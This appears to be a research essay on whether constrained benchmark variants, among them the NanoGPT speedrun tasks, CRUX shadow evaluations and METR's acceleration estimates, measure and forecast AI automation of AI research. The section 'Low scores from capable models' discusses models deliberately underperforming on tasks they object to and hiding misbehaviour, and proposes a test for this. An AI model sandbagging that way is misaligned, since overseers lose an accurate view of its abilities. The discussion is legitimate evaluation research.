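The NanoGPT speedrun has a series of published solutions to withhold, while most research problems have only one. It is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each of the 21 records comes with its code and a description of what changed.

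Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. If $t_i$ is the training time of the starting record, $t_{i+1}$ that of the next one and $t'_{i+1}$ the agent's time, the score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

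For example, if people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it from 10 to 9.5, the agent has recovered 25 percent of the improvement. Any change that saves time counts, even if it differs from the record holder's.

The team tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, none recovered more than 20 percent of the human speed-up on average. They tended to do worse on later records, where people had already found the easier speed-ups.

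A separate experiment tested whether o3-mini could build on its own work. It started each task from the code it had written for the previous task, rather than from the human record, and received full hints about what to do next. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 percent of the second speed-up when it started from the human code. This matters for any forecast of automated research because a research program depends on its own earlier results, and their faults accumulate.

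All the records were public, and some probably predate the models' knowledge cutoffs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that neither R1 nor o3-mini came close to reproducing the human speed-ups. The low scores are good evidence that these models weren't copying the winning code from memory.

A newer model's high score on the same tasks would be much harder to interpret. The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer (the part of a training program that adjusts the model's weights). Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models. A model that adds Muon to an early record today was probably trained on text about it, so removing the hints no longer withholds the method. A fair test would start from the latest record, or at least from one set after the model's training cutoff.

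### Giving the method back

An agent may score low on a withheld-method task either because it didn't think of a good method or because it couldn't have made one work. Researchers can distinguish these cases by telling the agent the withheld method and measuring how much its score improves. All three benchmarks include a version of this experiment.

| Benchmark and model | Method withheld | Method revealed |
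|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, o3-mini | Under 20% of the human speed-up | 16% from a short paper, 20% from a plain description, 41% from pseudocode |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues, GPT-5 | 1 of 15 runs beat the baseline | 0 of 5 runs, from a brief description |
| *NatureBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 | Matched the paper on 33 of 90 tasks | Came within 5% of it, or better, on 30 of 90, from the full paper |

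The figures for o3-mini with hints are averages over five ways of organizing its attempts. Pseudocode, which lays out a program's steps partly in English, helped o3-mini far more than prose did. Similarly, in the Brainfuck experiment, ready-made code helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 but written advice didn't. R1, however, often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make complex changes and broke the program. It did best with all three kinds of hint at once.

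Information about an unfamiliar tool didn't help either. One speedrun record relies on FlexAttention, a feature of the programming library PyTorch released in August 2024, possibly after the models' training cutoffs. When the team gave o3-mini an article explaining FlexAttention with examples, the share of the speed-up it recovered fell from 10 to 6 percent.

The GPT-5 runs show that an agent can describe an idea correctly and still fail to carry it out. One hint suggested training a second model to generate extra practice data so that a robot-control program would learn faster. The agent's written plan captured the idea accurately, but the second model never generated anything, and the final score was less than 2 percent of the published one. Throughout the run, the agent kept predicting that its results were about to improve.

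Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that these agents are limited more by their ability to carry out ideas than by their ability to come up with them. The three experiments together support this for the models tested, but an agent told to use a particular method may have to attempt something harder than it would have chosen. The hints therefore test whether an agent can use that method, and the results might understate how much it would benefit from a good idea suited to its abilities.

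*NatureBench* puts more weight on ideas, attributing 45.1 percent of the failures to the wrong choice of method and 24.4 percent to a lack of time or computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Opus 4.6 did no better when it was given the right method. The likely reason is that the labels come from comparing a failed attempt with a paper that succeeded, which makes the agent's method look like the mistake even if the agent couldn't have got the paper's method to work in four hours.

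Despite both results, the 20-odd nearly identical proposals for continual learning show that agents' ideas lack variety. Better engineering wouldn't fix that, so the lack of ideas would become the main obstacle as engineering improves. Models have become much better at engineering since o3-mini and GPT-5, and repeating the hint experiments with current models would show whether it already has. If so, a one-paragraph description of the missing method should now raise their scores a lot.

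### Banning a technique in a research task

These three benchmarks withhold one specific method but ban nothing, so agents can use every other method, including the one they would have picked anyway. For example, removing the published method for continual learning doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that was never going to propose it.

A ban would push the agent harder to abandon its usual techniques. NeoCoder's procedure would work here with little change. Researchers would run the agent several times, identify the technique its solutions share, ban that technique and run the agent again. For continual learning, that would mean banning penalties on changes to important weights. The published method relies on a different idea, so at least one good solution would still be allowed. A second group of runs with the same budget and no ban would provide the default score.

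The ban would be harder to enforce than one in a programming exercise. The agents gave one recipe four different names without being asked to disguise it. An automatic measure of how different the code looks could easily count these as four separate inventions, so someone who knows the field would have to read the code.

An agent that proposes the same idea 20 times may have no other ideas, or it may start with the most familiar one and have no reason to look further. Banning that idea would distinguish between these explanations, which withholding a method can't do. Under the ban, the agent's score should fall sharply if it has no other ideas; otherwise, it should find another method that works about as well.

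## Do results under artificial constraints say anything about automating AI development?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers claim it measures, and predictive validity if its scores predict performance in the real work. A test can have one without the other. A vocabulary quiz might predict law students' grades even though it doesn't test legal skill. A perfect measure of originality would predict little about performance in a job that rarely requires it.

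Most disputes so far concern construct validity, such as whether a score gap shows retrieval. None of the studies tested whether a model's score on a variant predicts how much the model contributes to AI research. Hume's remark that his puzzles matched candidates' past work comes closest, but it is about human candidates rather than models.

A variant is worth running only if its score improves a forecast of usefulness that already uses the default score. A correlation between variant scores and usefulness isn't enough, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Their scores in base-9 addition would probably correlate with their usefulness in AI research even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

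### The parts of AI development

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into coming up with and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. It notes that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how directly rising scores translate into productivity. The table divides the work a little differently, to show which parts the variants in earlier sections test.

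| Part of the work | Variants that exercise it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Unfamiliar languages, withheld methods | Huge existing codebases, training runs across many machines |
| Tuning | Withheld methods with a score to improve | Runs too expensive to repeat |
| Choosing questions | Almost none; free exploration of altered worlds comes closest | Weighing importance against cost |
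| Designing experiments | Altered physical laws | Experiments that take days or use scarce chips |
| Judging results | Altered physical laws, withheld methods | Results with no score to compare |
| Abandoning dead ends | Bans, altered physical laws, withheld methods | Approaches that fail slowly and ambiguously |

Altered arithmetic, reordered alphabets and strange chess positions aren't in the table because none of them directly tests these parts. They can show that a model depends on familiar conditions, but that is only weak evidence about whether it could automate AI development.

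Constrained tasks cover choosing research questions least well. They can hardly test this ability, because the researcher who writes the task has already chosen the question. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that choosing questions differs in kind from solving problems, because it combines a problem's importance, its practicality and the needs of a field in ways that are hard to specify formally.

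### The case for unfamiliar tasks

Automating AI development may depend on methods that don't exist yet, which a model can't look up. If so, a test that lets models look up existing methods will make automation look closer than it is.

Bisht and colleagues give a reason to think models would struggle here. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers converged on similar ideas. They suspect the cause is the stage of training that rewards a model for answers human raters prefer, because raters tend to prefer familiar ones. The finding is consistent with the 20-odd nearly identical proposals for continual learning in *ResearchGym*. An ordinary task wouldn't reveal this weakness if the popular idea works.

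Bisht and colleagues also argue that models can't learn from published papers when to abandon a hypothesis, because journals rarely print failures. That is probably true of papers, but developers also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, where a model fails many times. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous discovery is more feasible where results can be checked quickly, as in mathematics. AI research falls between fields with fast and slow checking, since a small experiment takes minutes but a large training run can take weeks.

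The other argument for unfamiliar tasks is that models now get similar scores on familiar ones. Six agents scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores in the unusual programming languages spanned almost 90 points.

But a wide spread of scores is useful only if it reflects a relevant ability, and an irrelevant constraint can also spread scores out. SWE-bench Verified and the tests in unusual programming languages ranked Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 differently. At most one of these rankings can match how much the three models would help with AI research, and nobody has measured which, if either, does.

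### The case against them

Much real progress comes from applying known methods to new cases, so a test that blocks retrieval removes a skill the work needs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys earlier experiments, including two good examples. The company Prime Intellect used agents to search through training configurations for the NanoGPT speedrun, and reported in May 2026 that the agents had beaten the speedrun's human baseline. Anthropic ran agents in parallel to find ways of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and reported an improvement over a limited human comparison. In both cases the agents had a fixed score to improve and could try many things.

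This objection is a strong argument against forecasting productivity from a variant's score alone. A company that wants to know how much work an agent will save next month should look at default tasks, where the agent can search and use every known method. The objection is weaker against comparing the default score with the variant score, because the default score still includes the useful skill and the variant score shows how much performance remains without it.

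Critics can also say that odd rules test patience or bookkeeping rather than research. The results often support this. Adding two integers in Brainfuck is mostly carrying digits, and most of GPT-5's illegal chess moves came from overlooking a check. In some *DiscoverPhysics* runs, the model found the right law but failed because its code divided by zero.

But agents on long research projects also have to remember their instructions, budget and earlier results for days, and they don't always manage it. This kind of bookkeeping is a different skill from carrying digits, and a short puzzle with strange rules doesn't test it.

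### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues, in a project called CRUX, ran a test that is much closer to real AI research, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. As in *ResearchGym* or *NatureBench*, the agent isn't given the method, but it can search the whole web because the answer isn't there.

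The team used one research question from each of two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether a language model's personas can be broken into traits, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns, without access to the right answers, when a model for tabular data has become much less accurate on new data. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own computer, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for GPUs.

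| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Apart from logistics such as supplying credentials, people had to step in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

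The agents' opening ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the original authors' early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas failed. On the tabular-data question, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it set out to write a paper arguing that the detector couldn't work, rather than look for a better approach or a fairer test. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the work, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

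Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to backtrack from dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions. The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. These reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and wrote papers that exceeded the page limit.

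The team reran the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at scale. It did better in one respect, finding and using a real dataset in which the data had shifted.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the two scores. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human researchers attempted the tasks in the same six days, and the original authors had worked for months. The logs are better evidence than the scores, since quitting a search after 14 of 120 hours is a mistake regardless of who grades the work. The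 tested models are also no longer the newest. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Constrained variants had already shown some of the same behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a wrong law in *DiscoverPhysics* with 11 rounds of experiments unused, and GPT-6 Astra stopped exploring its simulated rooms after about 40 turns, even when it had 500. This gives the variants some construct validity as tests of persistence. But the unusual rules weren't needed to find this weakness, because an ordinary benchmark showed it too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve small language models, includes a note that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

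### The same failures in larger samples

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 100 tasks instead of two. They object that simulated worlds make experiments cheap but less realistic, so they built their tasks from published research in seven scientific fields. The agent learns what earlier work had found and left unresolved, but not the published study's method or conclusion. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for 800 runs in total. The researchers sorted the failures into 45 patterns with help from human experts and a judge model that could inspect each run's code and data.

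They conclude that the agents share one basic limitation: they don't check their output against their findings, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or question their approach. This matches the two CRUX runs well. The limitation affects judging results and abandoning dead ends, which most constrained variants barely test.

The diagnosis is less secure than one might expect from the number of runs. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the patterns that require judging how deeply an agent thought, and those patterns matter most here. They also attribute the patterns to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same ones appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the study can't separate the two causes.

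The nonprofit evaluator METR has tested judgment more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest tests of public models and warn that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation involves choosing a question as well as an experiment, so this test measures a skill that constrained variants miss. The account doesn't include the number of designs or how the staff would have rated designs by people, so their standard may have been very high.

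### Faster progress without new ideas

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that agents can have more than a small effect on AI development even if they rarely have new ideas and give up too early.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

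If 80 percent is AI's share of the added speed, and progress is twice as fast as before, then AI supplies 0.8 of the one added unit of speed. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast as it would otherwise be.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

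Improved training methods could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But these models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they would also have raised the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

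AI can speed up AI development even if it rarely comes up with new ideas, because it can do the parts of the work that don't need them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far this could go. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of research time goes on engineering, tuning and similar tasks, and that AI makes these $s$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

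$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.6$ and $s = 6$, the factor is 2, so agents could double the pace of research without contributing any original ideas. Even if engineering took no time, the factor would be only $1/0.4 = 2.5$, because people would still need the other 40 percent of the time to choose questions and judge results.

On this model, constrained variants are a poor guide to the speed-up so far, but they could be a good guide to when it will level off. That depends on whether the speed-up really has a ceiling. When engineering takes little effort, researchers can test ten mediocre ideas instead of picking one good one, so search can partly replace judgment, as it did in the speedrun. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But testing more ideas takes more computing power, which Chan and colleagues list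 among the things that could limit acceleration.

Constrained variants could also help check METR's estimate. The index measures progress on benchmarks, where scores can rise because of contamination or narrow training. Researchers could run freshly made variants on several generations of Claude models. If the rate of progress had doubled on the default tasks but not on the variants, the acceleration would look much less like a general gain in ability.

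### Low scores from capable models

A test of research ability measures ability only if the model is trying. If a model quietly did worse work because it objected to a task, its low score would look like a lack of ability. Chan and colleagues raise the related concern that AI systems' attempts to hide misbehavior could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Researchers could test for low effort by giving a model the same coding tasks under two descriptions, one presenting the work as capabilities research and the other as safety research.

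Only the stated purpose would differ, so memory or difficulty couldn't explain a gap in scores. Low effort could also explain a low score on a constrained variant, since a model might treat the ban as pointless or the task's purpose as suspicious.

Nothing suggests that this happened in the studies of odd languages or altered physics, which give a model little to object to. But it could distort tests of whether a model can automate AI development, since a model might object to doing that. Testers also need to know whether the developer has restricted the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A low score from a restricted public model is weak evidence of what the unrestricted version can do inside the company.

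### What developers use for their risk thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. A score on a research task, constrained or ordinary, cannot directly show whether a company has reached that threshold.

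METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as relying heavily on internal sets of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. The task sets aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them block familiar solutions.

METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It mainly criticized the survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The same possibility limits what constrained variants can show, because agents that fail a test of whether they can replace researchers may already be making those researchers much faster.

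By August Anthropic was close to its threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

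When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. This is relevant evidence from real work, but Kirgis and colleagues looked for it in the 81-page GPT-5.6 system card and didn't find it.

### A study that would test the forecasts

To find out whether constrained variants predict anything, researchers would need three measurements for each of many models: its score on default tasks, its score on variants of those tasks, and how much it helps with real research. They could then fit

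$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 V + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the help with research, $D$ the default score, $V$ the variant score and $\varepsilon$ the error. The variants have predictive value of their own if $\beta_2$ is clearly above zero.

The hard part is measuring $Y$. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a promising method. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Random assignment avoids the weakness of staff surveys, because nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken with the other model.

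That was a pilot, and its task covers engineering and tuning with a clear score. A fuller study would add an open question of the kind CRUX used and have experts grade the results without knowing which model had helped. It could also track some of the measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes for companies, such as how researchers divide their time.

The small number of models is a serious obstacle. A study needs about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the variant score and research help after controlling for the default score, and about 86 if the correlation is 0.3. Only a few companies build leading models, and models from the same company aren't fully independent because they share data and training methods.

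A design that needs fewer resources would use pairs of models that tie on familiar benchmarks. For each pair, researchers would use only new constrained variants to forecast which model will do better on real research, publish the forecast, and then measure how both models do. With ten independent pairs, guessing would get at least nine right about 1 percent of the time and at least eight right more than 5 percent of the time. The forecasts would therefore have to be right for at least nine pairs to make a convincing case.
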